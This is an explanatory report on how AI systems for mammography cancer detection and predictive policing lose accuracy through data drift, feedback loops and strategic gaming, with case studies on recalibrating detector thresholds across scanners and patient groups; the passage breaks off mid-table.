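# How AI for cancer detection and predictive policing loses accuracy, and how to maintain it

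## What these systems do and why their accuracy can fall

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems for cancer detection and predictive policing are statistical models that learn patterns from past records and apply them to new cases. A cancer detector uses a medical image to estimate how likely a patient is to have a tumour. A predictive policing system estimates where crime is likely to occur, or which people are likely to commit crimes or be victims of them. People then act on these estimates. For example, a clinic may call a patient back for further tests, or a police commander may send a patrol to a block.

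Both uses depend on new cases resembling those in the training data. But hospitals replace their scanners, diseases become more or less common, police forces change whom they arrest, and some people have good reason to avoid detection. Accuracy can then fall even though the software has not changed. Whoever runs the system needs to know which change has occurred, because a fix for one can worsen the effects of another.

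### From an image to a decision

In Germany's breast screening programme, staff take four X-ray images (mammograms) of each woman, and two radiologists read them independently. If either reader finds something suspicious, a conference of radiologists decides whether to recall the woman. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 461,818 women screened in this programme at 12 sites, where radiologists could choose to read with an AI system called Vara MG.

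Vara MG uses convolutional neural networks, which are layered models that learn visual patterns from labelled examples. Its developers trained them on more than 2 million images. The labels came from radiologists' reports, their markings on the images, and biopsies, and later screening rounds confirmed the normal cases. For a new examination, the system scores each image, combines those scores with those from any earlier mammograms of the same woman, and produces one number between 0 (least suspicious) and 1 (most suspicious).

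That number can lead to a decision only once someone sets a threshold, the score above which the system flags a case. Vara MG has one threshold for tagging an examination as normal and another for a "safety net", an alert that appears when a radiologist has judged an examination normal but the system scores it as highly suspicious. The developers chose both thresholds using older German screening data, aiming to tag about 60% of examinations as normal and trigger the alert for 1.5%. In the study, the shares were 56.7% and 1.5%.

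Other products use other scales. Transpara, from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical, scores each examination from 1 to 10. *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness* describes a calibration that puts roughly a tenth of examinations at each score. A 10 therefore means roughly that an examination ranks among the most suspicious tenth of those used for calibration, and a clinic with different patients or machines may see more or fewer than a tenth of its own women score 10. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* used a product from the South Korean company Lunit and counted every score above 10% as a recall, on the vendor's advice. Lowering any such threshold catches more cancers but also flags more healthy women.

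### Predicting places and people

Place-based prediction forecasts where and when crime is likely. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, describe PredPol, a commercial product that the Los Angeles police and other US forces were using at the time. Its model comes from the study of earthquakes, where one shock makes further shocks nearby more likely for a while. The predicted rate of incidents in region *r* at time *t* is

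$$\lambda_r(t) = \mu_r + \sum_{t_i < t} k\,\omega\, e^{-\omega (t - t_i)}$$

Here $\mu_r$ is the region's background rate, each $t_i$ is the time of a past incident there, $k$ sets how much one incident raises the predicted rate, and $\omega$ sets how fast that effect fades. A burglary yesterday counts for more than one last month. Each day officers go to the areas with the highest predicted rates, and whatever they record enters the next calculation. The model uses no information about residents. Its data cover only incidents that residents reported or officers discovered, so it predicts what police will record rather than all crime.

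Person-based prediction scores how likely someone is to commit a crime or be the victim of one. Montana, Nagin and colleagues (2023), in *Cohort bias in predictive risk assessments of future criminal justice system involvement*, built such models for research, using data on 1,057 people from Chicago. The simplest model used six facts about a person, including sex, race, self-control in adolescence and family poverty, to estimate the probability of an arrest between the ages of 17 and 24. Courts and social services use such scores to decide how to treat someone, and police can use them to choose whom to watch. The label in these models is an arrest, which depends on what the police do as well as on what the person does.

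### Measuring accuracy

The rest of this report uses four measures. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system flags. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it does not flag. The recall rate is the share of screened people whom a programme calls back for further tests or, for an AI reader, the share it would call back. Positive predictive value is the share of flags that are correct.

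Suppose 10,000 women attend screening and a detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. The table compares the case where 80 of the women have cancer with the case where 40 do.

| | 80 with cancer | 40 with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers flagged | 72 | 36 |
| Cancers missed | 8 | 4 |
| False alarms | 496 | 498 |
| Recall rate | 5.7% | 5.3% |
| Positive predictive value | 12.7% | 6.7% |

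The model is the same in both columns. Its flags are right half as often in the second because there are fewer cancers to find but nearly as many false alarms, which come from the roughly 9,900 healthy women. The recall rate also barely changes, so a manager who watched only that figure would hardly notice the drop in accuracy.

Low positive predictive values are normal in screening. Across the whole German study, the programme recalled 41.9 women per 1,000 and found cancer in 6.2, so 14.9% of recalled women had cancer. Sensitivity is harder to measure because a clinic learns of a missed cancer only when it is found later. Researchers therefore count interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a normal screen and before the next screening round. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports results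 from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or to the usual reading by two radiologists. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. These figures are a good baseline, but they describe radiologists using one product in Sweden in 2021 and 2022, and accuracy may differ at another clinic or in a later year.

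### Three kinds of drift

These systems receive an input, $X$ (an image, a list of past incidents, a person's record), and try to predict the truth about a target, $Y$. Drift is a change after deployment in how often each kind of input occurs, $P(X)$, in how common the target is, $P(Y)$, or in the probability of the target given a particular input, $P(Y \mid X)$. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of how medical systems degrade, gives the standard definitions.

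**Covariate shift** is a change in $P(X)$ while $P(Y \mid X)$ stays the same. Its causes include new scanners, software updates, new imaging protocols and a different mix of patients, all of which *CheXstray* (2022) lists as common in medical imaging. The women are no more or less ill than before, but the model now works on images of a kind that was rare in its training data. In policing, an equivalent shift would occur if a force started to score a much younger population than the one in its training data, while people with any given record were still arrested as often as before.

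**Prevalence shift**, also called label shift, is a change in $P(Y)$ while $P(X \mid Y)$ stays the same. For example, tumours become more or less common but look the same. Screening programmes cause this shift as they mature. In the German study, readers without AI found an estimated 7.8 cancers per 1,000 women at a first screen and 5.2 at later ones, so a new programme's detection rate should drop once most of the women it screens are returning. In policing, the long fall in crime that began in the United States and elsewhere in the early 1990s lowered $P(Y)$ for any model trained on earlier years.

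Prevalence shift also alters $P(Y \mid X)$. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a flagged woman has cancer equal the odds for women in general multiplied by a factor that depends only on how well the flag separates women with cancer from those without it. If the odds for women in general halve, the odds for a flagged woman halve too, as in the table above. The same adjustment applies to every score, so the shift is fairly easy to correct.

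**Concept shift** is a change in $P(Y \mid X)$ that a different base rate cannot explain. In a policing example, Montana and colleagues trained models to predict arrest using data on people born between 1979 and 1988, then applied them to people born in the mid-1990s. The simplest model overpredicted arrest in the younger group by about 89%, and a fuller one with 35 features overpredicted it by 56%. A general fall in arrests would account for part of that. But the links between individual risk factors and arrest had also changed, and the researchers concluded that correcting for the overall trend would not be enough. When they retrained the models on the younger group, on average only 53% of the people the original models placed in the top quarter of risk were still there. The fuller model's overall ability to rank people fell only from 0.730 to 0.712, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1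 is perfect, so checking that figure alone would have missed most of the problem.

Real events often involve several kinds of drift at once. During the coronavirus pandemic, hospitals introduced new diagnosis codes. According to *An operational guide to translational clinical machine learning in academic medical centers*, models trained on the older codes performed worse from 2020 onwards because both the mix of codes and the relationships between them had changed. A fever and a cough pointed to a different diagnosis in April 2020 than they had a year earlier.

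The distinction has practical weight. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, point out that recalibration, which means resetting the threshold or rescaling the scores without retraining, often corrects a prevalence shift. Applied to a scanner change it can badly damage the model, and the two are easy to mistake for each other because both can move the scores in a similar way. (Their written definition of prevalence shift holds $P(Y \mid X)$ fixed, where the standard one holds $P(X \mid Y)$ fixed. Their method follows the standard one.)

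### Change that the system causes

Some changes, such as a manufacturer updating its scanners, happen whether or not a hospital uses AI, but others happen only because a system is in use. Google's model for predicting influenza from search queries was accurate at first, but by 2013 it was overpredicting the disease by a factor of two. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, attributes the failure partly to changes in how people searched, some of which resulted from Google's changes to its product, though the company released few details.

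*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a general theory of such cases. A prediction is performative if acting on it changes the outcome it was meant to predict. One of the paper's examples is forecasting where crime will happen, which sends police to places where their presence may deter it. If they do deter it, the forecast looks wrong. A prediction can also help make itself come true. A bank that judges a borrower risky charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

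Ordinary machine learning looks for the model with the smallest average error on a fixed population. Perdomo and colleagues let the population depend on the model:

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's settings, $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ is the population of cases that results once people act on that model, $Z$ is a case drawn from that population, and $\ell$ is the penalty for error. The performative risk, $\mathrm{PR}(\theta)$, is the average penalty over that population. The usual response to falling accuracy is to retrain on recent data. The paper shows that repeated retraining can settle on a model that fits the data it generates, but only under certain conditions, one of which is that the population does not react too strongly to small changes in the model. Otherwise, retraining may never settle.

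A model at such a resting point may not have the smallest possible error. Suppose an event has a 70% probability, and any prediction raises that probability by a tenth of the prediction's distance from 50%. Retraining settles at a prediction of about 72.2%, which matches the resulting probability. By the paper's formula for this kind of case, however, predicting 75% gives the smallest error, even though the true probability is then 72.5%. The higher prediction pushes the probability further from 50%, which makes the event easier to predict. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) distinguishes learning, which fits predictions to outcomes, from steering, which changes outcomes to make them easier to predict. Good results on data gathered after deployment can come from either.

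The effect can also occur through the records alone. A feedback loop occurs when a system's output changes the data later used to train or judge it, whether or not anyone intends this. For example, police patrols may find crime mainly where a forecast has sent them.

### Change that people make to defeat it

Strategic adaptation is deliberate. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, illustrate it with school admissions. The number of books in a household correlates with a child's success at school, but if a school selected on that number, parents could fill an attic with books nobody reads. The paper treats the problem as a game. A player called Jury publishes a classifier $f$, which returns +1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection. A second player, Contestant, starts with features $x$ and may change them at a cost $c$. The best response is

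$$\Delta(x) = \arg\max_{x'}\; f(x') - c(x, x')$$

that is, the new features $x'$ for which the verdict minus the cost of the change is greatest. Moving from rejection to acceptance is worth 2, so Contestant changes only if some acceptable set of features costs less than 2 to reach. Jury should therefore choose a classifier that stays accurate after everyone has made their best move. Hardt and colleagues tested this on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, and their method beat a standard classifier even when there was little gaming. The spammers' costs in that test were the researchers' estimates.

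For policing, most depends on the model's cost term, which represents how hard it is for people to change what the classifier measures. A burglar can easily move to another street, but nobody can undo a past arrest. The original model also assumes that people know the classifier exactly. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) drops that assumption, so Contestant has to estimate the rule from examples. This is closer to an offender's position, since offenders never see the software but may see the patrols. Secrecy slows such learning, but Hardt and colleagues doubt that it is a lasting defence, because details leak and outsiders can often infer a rule from its decisions.

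Perdomo and colleagues note that strategic classification is mathematically a special case of performative prediction. In practice, feedback loops and adversaries pose considerably different problems, because an agency can study a feedback loop in its own records, while an adversary may change methods again after each repair.

### Tumours, pathogens and offenders

A cancer detector can lose accuracy through any of the three kinds of drift, but tumours in general cannot adapt to it as germs or criminals might. Cells within a tumour do mutate and compete, and a tumour that the detector misses may go on growing. But Metzger and Goff (2016), in *A Sixth Modality of Infectious Disease*, explain that a cancer arises from the patient's own cells and normally stays in that patient, so the lineage ends when the patient dies, if not before. The next patient's cancer arises from her own cells and inherits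 nothing from the tumour that the detector missed.

A few transmissible cancers are exceptions. One has spread among dogs for thousands of years through sexual contact, and two lineages pass between Tasmanian devils through bites. *Transcriptomics of mussel transmissible cancer MtrBTN2 suggests accumulation of multiple cancer traits* reports eight more in bivalve molluscs such as mussels. In humans, Metzger and Goff report only isolated transfers, mostly through transplants or from mother to fetus, and no spread through a population.

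Pathogens spread between patients, so a diagnostic test can affect which variants become common. If a mutation hides a bacterium from the test in use, people who carry it go untreated and infect others, and the variant becomes more common because of the test. This process, called diagnostic escape, requires no intent and occurred with a chlamydia variant in Sweden. It depends on a suitable mutation, continued transmission and many clinics using the same test, and it happens only as fast as the infection spreads.

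Offenders can change their behaviour within days, without the mutation and cell division that a cancer needs to adapt. Someone who notices that patrols now pass a certain car park can go elsewhere and tell a friend. CSET expects machine learning to struggle most in settings like this, where other people have an incentive to subvert the model. Offenders clearly have that incentive, but they must also be able to work out what the system is doing and find a response worth the effort.

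## Setting a cancer detector's threshold when scanners and patients differ

A cancer detector usually comes with a threshold that the vendor chose using images from other places. The first maintenance task is to test that threshold on the hospital's own images before anyone relies on it, and to repeat the test whenever the imaging equipment changes. Later studies often cite an example from the breast screening service in Aberdeen, Scotland.

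### The Aberdeen software update

In a 2023 study, researchers in Aberdeen ran Mia, a detector from the British company Kheiron Medical Technologies, on 55,916 past screens from April 2016 to March 2019. All the images came from five machines of one model, the Hologic Selenia Dimensions. Kheiron had trained Mia on images from four manufacturers, including Hologic, but had not evaluated it on this model. Mia gives each examination a score from 0 to 1, and Kheiron had preset the threshold at 0.1117. At that threshold, Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the women, compared with the 5.0% the screening service had recalled.

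The researchers gave the vendor a sample of 16,204 screens to calculate a local threshold. The first attempt, 0.2938, exposed a second problem. When they plotted Mia's monthly recall rate for each machine, the rate jumped at a date that varied by machine.

The jumps came on different dates, whereas a change in the women attending would probably have affected every machine at about the same time. Mia had not changed during the study either, so the researchers checked the image headers. Hospitals store mammograms in a standard format called DICOM, and each file's header lists the machine, its software version and many of its settings. The jumps coincided with an upgrade of the machines' own software from version 1.7 to version 1.8, which four of the five machines received at different times. Mia's monthly recall rate ranged from 8.3% to 13.2% on the old version and from 23.8% to 38.6% on the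 new one. The first human reader's monthly rate stayed in much the same range (3.8% to 6.9% before, 2.5% to 7.9% after), so the upgrade had affected Mia far more than the radiologists.

Kheiron then set a threshold of 0.2712 for the old version and 0.4319 for the new one. The sample contained so few cancers from upgraded machines that the researchers had to supply 35 more to make the second threshold reliable.

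The team tested the new thresholds on the 45,444 screens that the vendor had not used to set them. Mia's recall rate fell from 48.3% at the preset threshold to 13.0%, compared with 5.4% for the first human reader. Mia now flagged 277 of the 303 cancers that screening had found, down from 298, so the new thresholds would have missed 21 more of these cancers while avoiding about 16,000 recalls. Mia still flagged more of them than the first reader, who caught 261, and it also flagged 47 of 138 interval cancers. But UK standards call for a final recall rate below 9% after double reading, so even with the new thresholds, Mia recalled too many women to make decisions alone.

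De Vries, Lip and colleagues later ran a newer version of Mia at the same service, alongside the live screening of 10,889 women (*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, 2026). Because of the earlier trouble, the service paused all hardware and software changes to its machines during the study. Kheiron advised recalibrating beforehand, but time and governance constraints prevented this, so the team used thresholds derived from the older local data. Mia flagged 14.6% of the women, fairly close to the earlier 13.0%. The researchers could not tell whether the difference came from ordinary variation or another software change before the study.

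The service could accept that rate because Mia could not recall women for further tests itself. If Mia flagged a woman whom the usual readers had cleared, senior readers looked again. They reviewed 1,345 such examinations, recalled 55 women and found 11 more cancers. With a stricter threshold, they would have reviewed 896 examinations and found 10 of those 11 cancers. The number of false alarms a service can accept therefore depends on what happens after a flag.

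### Old thresholds in London

Thresholds can also go out of date without any single upgrade causing it. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested Google's mammography system in the UK's National Health Service (NHS). They used data from 2016 to set a threshold for each of two London screening services. Between November 2023 and February 2024, they ran a silent trial on 9,266 women at the services' 12 sites, in which the system scored new examinations as they arrived but its results did not affect anyone's care.

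After about two weeks, the system's recall rate was 11.3% at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. The team used recall rate as a stand-in for accuracy because nobody yet knew which women had cancer. They decided that the AI's recall rate should exceed the first reader's by at most two percentage points. The expected number of cases going to arbitration, where further readers settle a disagreement, also had to stay below 2.5 times the usual level.

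The team raised the thresholds, and the AI's recall rate fell to 6.7% at the first service and 10% at the second. First readers at both services recalled 4.7% in that period. The AI therefore just met the two-point limit at the first service but still exceeded it by more than three points at the second.

Two weeks is a short time to judge a threshold. Kelly and colleagues found that both the AI's results and the radiologists' varied substantially from week to week. Between the two periods, the first readers' recall rate rose at one service and fell at the other, so the benchmark changed too. The whole trial found only 73 cancers, an average of fewer than ten a week, and they were more common after the reset than before it. A team that adjusts its threshold every time the weekly figures change may be reacting to chance.

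The researchers name several likely causes for the original mismatch, including newer machines, a different mix of cases and human readers whose specificity had risen since 2016. A difference between machines was already present in the older data, where the system recalled 10.9% of women imaged on the Hologic Selenia Dimensions, the model used in Aberdeen, and 6.3% of those imaged on an older Hologic model. Results were otherwise similar across Hologic, GE and Siemens equipment, so comparing manufacturers alone would not have revealed the problem.

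### Good ranking with a bad threshold

A detector can rank cases well and still have a badly placed threshold. The usual measure of ranking is the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the share of healthy people falsely flagged, at every possible threshold. Leaving ties aside, the area under it is

$$\mathrm{AUC} = P(S_{\text{cancer}} > S_{\text{healthy}})$$

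that is, the probability that a randomly chosen case with cancer has a higher score, $S$, than a randomly chosen case without it.

The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If an update to a mammography machine raises every score without changing the order, the AUC stays the same, but many more healthy women score above the old threshold. Raising the threshold restores the earlier results exactly. If the update instead blurs some tumours, so that their scores drop among those of healthy women, the AUC falls, and moving the threshold can only trade missed cancers against false alarms.

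The London results look like the first case. Kelly and colleagues calculated the AUC per breast rather than per woman, and it was 0.98 in both the historical data and the silent trial, although the old thresholds recalled far too many women. But the trial had few cancers and only three months of follow-up, so it could have missed a modest decline. In Aberdeen, Mia had an AUC of 0.95 across the full set of screens, even though the preset threshold would have recalled almost half the women. In *Multi-vendor robustness analysis of a commercial artificial intelligence system* (2023), one detector had an AUC of 0.93 on Siemens machines and 0.92 on another manufacturer's, but at the same threshold it found 90.1% of cancers on the first and 81.8% on the second.

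But a detector can rank cases less accurately on one machine's images than on another's. *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography* (Schurz, Solander and colleagues, 2025) tested three AI systems on Swedish mammograms from GE and Philips machines. All three ranked cases significantly better on the Philips images. The AUC also differed between two regions that both used GE machines, probably because the machines' models and software versions differed.

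Thresholds transferred even less well. When the team set a threshold on Philips images and applied it to GE images, the three systems found 13% to 33% fewer cancers and raised 39% to 78% fewer false alarms. Applying a GE threshold to Philips images increased cancer detection by 11% to 33% and false alarms by 63% to 442%. A service with the first mismatch might welcome it for a while, because the fall in recalls would be visible long before the missed cancers.

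Roschewitz and colleagues warn that recalibration can damage a model after a scanner change. In Aberdeen, the vendor had confirmed cancers from both software versions, so it could see which of them each new threshold would miss. The London team had little data beyond the recall rate. If new equipment had made tumours harder to see, resetting the threshold by recall rate alone could have brought that rate back to normal without recovering the lost accuracy. Kelly and colleagues expect threshold changes to deal with moderate drift, but think that large changes in how machines produce images may require retraining.

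### What separate thresholds can repair

In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) tested device-specific thresholds on 22,673 mammograms from a Swiss screening programme that used one model each from Siemens, GE and Philips. They ran iCAD's ProFound AI, which scores examinations from 0 to 100. The median score was 10 on the Siemens machines, 8 on the GE machines and 3 on the Philips machines. For cancers found at screening, the medians were 75, 74 and 28 respectively. The gap between Philips and the others remained after the researchers adjusted for age, breast density and other differences between the women.

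Each threshold was chosen to give the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity. It was 23 for all the machines together, and 37 for Siemens, 16 for Philips and 30 for GE when each was set separately. The results in the table include both cancers found at screening and interval cancers diagnosed within a year.

| | Siemens | Philips | GE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, single threshold | 23.5% | 5.0% | 22.7% |
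| Flagged, own threshold | 12.9% | 8.4% | 17.2% |
| All cancers | 74 | 35 | 21 |
| Cancers flagged, single threshold | 67 | 23 | 19 |
| Cancers flagged, own threshold | 65 | 27 | 19 |
| Cancers found by double reading | 62 | 33 | 20 |

Separate thresholds cut the share of examinations flagged from 18.6% to 12.7%, mainly by removing false alarms on the Siemens machines. The number of cancers flagged rose only from 109 to 111 of 130, which could easily be chance. On the Philips machines, sensitivity rose from 65.7% to 77.1%, still below the 94.3% that double reading had reached. Even the lower overall flagging rate was about twice the 6.3% of examinations that the programme's radiologists sent to a consensus conference.

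The Philips result is a serious warning, although it rests on only 35 cancers. The comparison also favours the radiologists, since most of the cancers are known because they found them. A lower threshold would have caught more cancers on the Philips machines but caused more false alarms. The researchers chose and tested the thresholds on the same mammograms, so the results with separate thresholds are probably somewhat better than they would be on new mammograms.

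Blum and colleagues suspect that ProFound AI had seen too few Philips images in training. An iCAD executive told them that most of the training images came from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines, but the company has not published the details. Philips images do not seem difficult for AI in general, since the three systems in the Swedish study did better on them. A service therefore has to test the combination of detector and machine it intends to use. The vendor's licence is a poor substitute for this test, since it covered all three devices in the Swiss programme.

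Even with separate thresholds, radiologists who can see the scores may misread them. A score of 28 is typical of a cancer on the Philips machines but far below the typical score for one on the Siemens machines. A radiologist who moves between them might dismiss a suspicious finding because its score looks low. Blum and colleagues suggest that programmes warn radiologists about this, standardise their machines or, if necessary, stop using the AI on a particular device.

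### Differences between patients

The right threshold also depends on the ages of the women being screened. Schurz and colleagues set thresholds using only women aged 40 to 49 and applied them to the full Swedish screening population, aged 40 to 74. False alarms rose by 130% to 232%. Britain invites women to screening from age 50, so a threshold that suits Sweden may not suit Britain, even with identical machines.

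A small group of patients can shift a threshold without affecting the AUC much. Very dense breasts contain a lot of tissue that appears white on a mammogram and can hide a tumour. When Schurz and colleagues left women with the densest breasts out of the calibration sample, the AUC did not change significantly, but false alarms in the full population rose by 27% to 35%.

Women attending for the first time pose a different problem because radiologists have no earlier images for comparison. In the historical part of the NHS study, Google's system would have recalled 7.1% of these women, compared with 11.8% for the first human reader. Among returning women, the AI had the higher recall rate. A rule that ties the AI's recall rate to the radiologists' will therefore produce different thresholds as the share of first-time attenders changes.

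Hospitals with unusual patients have more reason to run their own test. Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York screens many women who have had breast cancer or have a high risk of it. AuntMinnie's *AI's performance in clinical settings may differ from literature* (2025), a radiology news report, describes how Sarah Eskreis-Winkler and colleagues tested Transpara there before introducing it. They assembled four groups of 200 mammograms: cancers found at screening, cancers missed at screening, normal examinations, and normal examinations of women who had previously had breast-conserving treatment. The vendor's benchmark was an elevated score for more than 90% of the cancers found at screening. Transpara met it, giving 73% a high score and 19% an intermediate one. But it gave an elevated score and also marked the right place in only about 80% of these cancers, a weakness that a local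 test of the scores alone would have missed.

### Evidence that performance can stay stable

Some systems have run for long periods without a visible problem. *Model Drift Analysis in Real-World Use of an AI Breast Cancer Screening* (Onieva, Louis and colleagues, 2022) covers 303,222 examinations at 66 US clinical settings over one year. The product's vendor, DeepHealth, did the analysis itself and published it on its website. At each of the product's three thresholds, the share of examinations marked suspicious varied by less than 1.5 percentage points from month to month.

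That is good evidence against a large shift across the whole customer base, but weaker evidence about any single clinic, because the analysis pools all 66. If an average-sized clinic's flagged share had tripled from 10% to 30%, the pooled share would have risen by only about 0.3 percentage points. The analysis also counts flags without checking them against diagnoses, so it cannot show whether the detector stayed accurate.

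Two results on independent data are also somewhat reassuring. In the German programme, thresholds that Vara MG's developers had set on older German data produced almost exactly the intended share of safety-net alerts. Google's system maintained its performance across five NHS services with different machines and reading practices, using a threshold tuned for each service. Both systems' thresholds were calibrated on local or national data, which is consistent with the Aberdeen and Swiss results.

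### Testing before use and after each change

The first step is to collect a local sample of past examinations with known outcomes, which should have the same mix of ages, breast densities and machines as the current service. The sample does not have to include every woman screened. Schurz and colleagues found that 5,201 examinations, with about five healthy controls for each cancer, gave nearly the same results as a full year of about 40,900 once they corrected for the sample's higher proportion of cancers. But the cancers and controls must come from the same machines and years. When the team combined cancers from GE machines with controls from Philips machines, the resulting thresholds raised false alarms by 59% to 137%.

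The limiting factor is the number of cancers in the data. Kelly and colleagues estimate that measuring sensitivity to within five percentage points requires 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers in each group of interest. At the rate of about 8 per 1,000 in their historical data, that means roughly 19,000 to 25,000 ordinary screens. Their own figure is 10,000 to 15,000, which fits only if cancers diagnosed later also count. Many clinics will have to pool their data or use a national collection, as the Aberdeen researchers proposed.

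The length of follow-up also affects the result. In the Swedish data, radiologists appeared to find 93% of cancers when the researchers counted only those diagnosed within 12 months, but 54% when they counted those diagnosed within 36 months. Short follow-up makes radiologists look better than they are because it leaves out many of the cancers they missed, so a hospital that sets the AI to match them will be matching an inflated detection rate. But with long follow-up, the hospital may have upgraded the machines that took the images by the time the outcomes are known.

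A **silent trial**, also known as shadow mode, fills that gap by running the system on current patients and equipment. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research‐Part 4* (2026) recommends this stage because past data may not reflect the mix of cases and images in actual use. In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* (2026), an NHS team ran a silent trial with the AI's results hidden from clinicians and used it to settle the system's configuration.

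A silent trial can also reveal faults outside the model. When de Vries and colleagues ran Mia alongside live screening in Aberdeen, an old coding error prevented the images of 4,992 women, 29.1% of the total, from reaching it. Mia did not read 10.4% of the examinations it received because they fell outside its intended use. A hospital should find out about such gaps before it reduces the number of human readers. Kelly and colleagues thought their trial of about eight weeks was too short to judge stability, and they recommend longer ones.

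The hospital can then set a **threshold for each device**, and for each software version if the scores differ between versions. It should first check that the detector still tends to score cancers higher than healthy cases, because a new threshold cannot fix a detector that no longer separates them. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026), a systematic review, points out that a screening programme buys one version of an AI system calibrated for particular hardware, and that both the version and the hardware are likely to change during the contract. The hospital should therefore also test again when the AI itself is updated.

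Finally, the hospital needs an **inventory** of everything that affects an image before it reaches the detector. Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues (2026) collected header data from 498 UK mammography machines for *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings That May Affect the Output*. Each of the seven machine models had two to seven software versions in use at once and several image-processing settings. One screening unit had a setting found nowhere else in the audit. These settings matter because most detectors work on processed images, which the machine has already sharpened and adjusted for human eyes.

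The X-ray dose also varied, which affects how grainy an image looks. Siemens machines used between 80% and 150% of the standard dose. Machines had different paddles for compressing the breast and different grids for blocking scattered X-rays. The audit did not measure how any of these differences affected an AI's scores, so they are only possible causes to check when scores change.

Headers make the inventory easier, but they are incomplete and sometimes wrong. Manufacturers also store the same information in different places, often as codes without a key. Sources disagree even about the software version installed in the Aberdeen upgrade. The original researchers called it 1.8, while Mackenzie and colleagues identify it as 1.10.0.412. Hologic's notes for 1.10.0.412 list a higher dose for small breasts and an optional change to how the breast edge appears. A hospital should therefore save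 the full version number and settings from the headers, along with the date of each change.

The inventory is useful only if maintenance staff tell the people who run the AI before changing anything. Mackenzie and colleagues warn that a hospital sometimes cannot reverse an update, so it is safer to upgrade one machine first and compare its scores with those of the others. A control chart of each machine's recall rate can reveal unannounced changes.

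## When the disease itself changes

A detector can also lose accuracy when the disease changes after training. In documented cases involving laboratory tests for infections, a bacterium and a malaria parasite both spread in forms that the usual test could not detect. The evidence is much weaker for cancers. Each patient's tumour starts afresh, so a missed tumour does not pass on the traits that hid it to other patients' tumours. But some kinds of tumour become more common, pathologists change what they call cancer, and harmless conditions that look like cancer appear.

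### Changes in the mix of tumours

Detectors find some kinds of tumour more easily than others. Overall sensitivity is therefore a weighted average:

$$\text{Sensitivity} = \sum_k w_k\, s_k$$

Here $w_k$ is the share of cancers of kind $k$, and $s_k$ is the detector's sensitivity for that kind. If each kind looks the same as before and only the shares change, overall sensitivity cannot fall below the lowest $s_k$.

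For breast cancer, that limit is reassuring. ecancer's *AI effective at detecting advanced breast cancer but misses some cases* describes a Korean study that ran Lunit's detector on 1,097 breast cancers diagnosed between 2014 and 2020. The detector missed 17.2% of luminal cancers, which have hormone receptors and often grow slowly. It missed 14.5% of triple-negative cancers, which are often aggressive and have neither hormone receptors nor an excess of the growth-promoting protein HER2. It missed 9% of HER2-positive cancers, which do have that excess. If 70% of a clinic's cancers are luminal and the other two kinds make up 15% each, the detector's sensitivity is 84.4%. If the luminal share rises to 80% and the others fall to 10% each, sensitivity drops to 83.9%, a change too small for any clinic to notice.

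Changes in who gets cancer can matter more, especially for models that use facts about the patient. As smoking declines, people who have never smoked make up a growing share of lung cancer patients in many countries. Most of them have adenocarcinoma, which can appear on a scan as a faint, hazy patch instead of a solid lump. A risk model that relies heavily on smoking history would underestimate their risk. A model that uses only the scan avoids this error but may have been trained on few such cases. Many developers train on scans from the US National Lung Screening Trial, which enrolled only people who had smoked heavily.

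Colorectal cancer before age 50 has become more common in the United States and several other countries since the 1990s. A risk model trained on records from before this rise would underestimate younger adults' risk, because age is one of its strongest predictors. Software that marks growths in colonoscopy video does not need the patient's age, so this trend should affect it less.

Vaccination against human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes nearly all cervical cancers, is making both the cancer and the abnormalities that precede it rarer. This prevalence shift means that a larger share of a detector's flags will be false alarms. The remaining abnormalities also come more often from HPV types that the vaccine does not cover, so a model trained before vaccination may have seen fewer examples of them. Recalibration can adjust for the lower prevalence, but only a test on recent cases can show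 whether the detector still recognises the remaining abnormalities.

### Which breast cancers AI misses

In the Korean study, which covered only invasive cancers, the detector missed 154, or 14%. According to AuntMinnie's *Particular breast cancer features contribute to AI mammography misses*, these tended to be small, low-grade tumours in younger women. The researchers classed 61.7% of the missed cancers as actionable, meaning roughly that the mammogram showed enough for a radiologist to act on. Dense tissue was the most common reason for a miss, with 56 cases, and another 22 tumours lay outside the main glandular area. The Radiological Society of North America's *AI false negatives in breast cancer* quotes one of the researchers advising radiologists to review the AI's output first and then re-examine the areas where it tends to fail.

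A German study, *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026), found a different pattern with a different product. It added Transpara to the usual two radiologists for 15,356 women. Together, they found 115 cancers, of which Transpara missed 13 and the two radiologists missed 10. The table compares Transpara with an average single radiologist. Its categories overlap because a lobular cancer, which tends to grow in thin lines of cells instead of a lump, can also be luminal.

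| Kind of invasive cancer | Total | Found by AI | Found by average radiologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luminal A-like | 59 | 53 | 40 |
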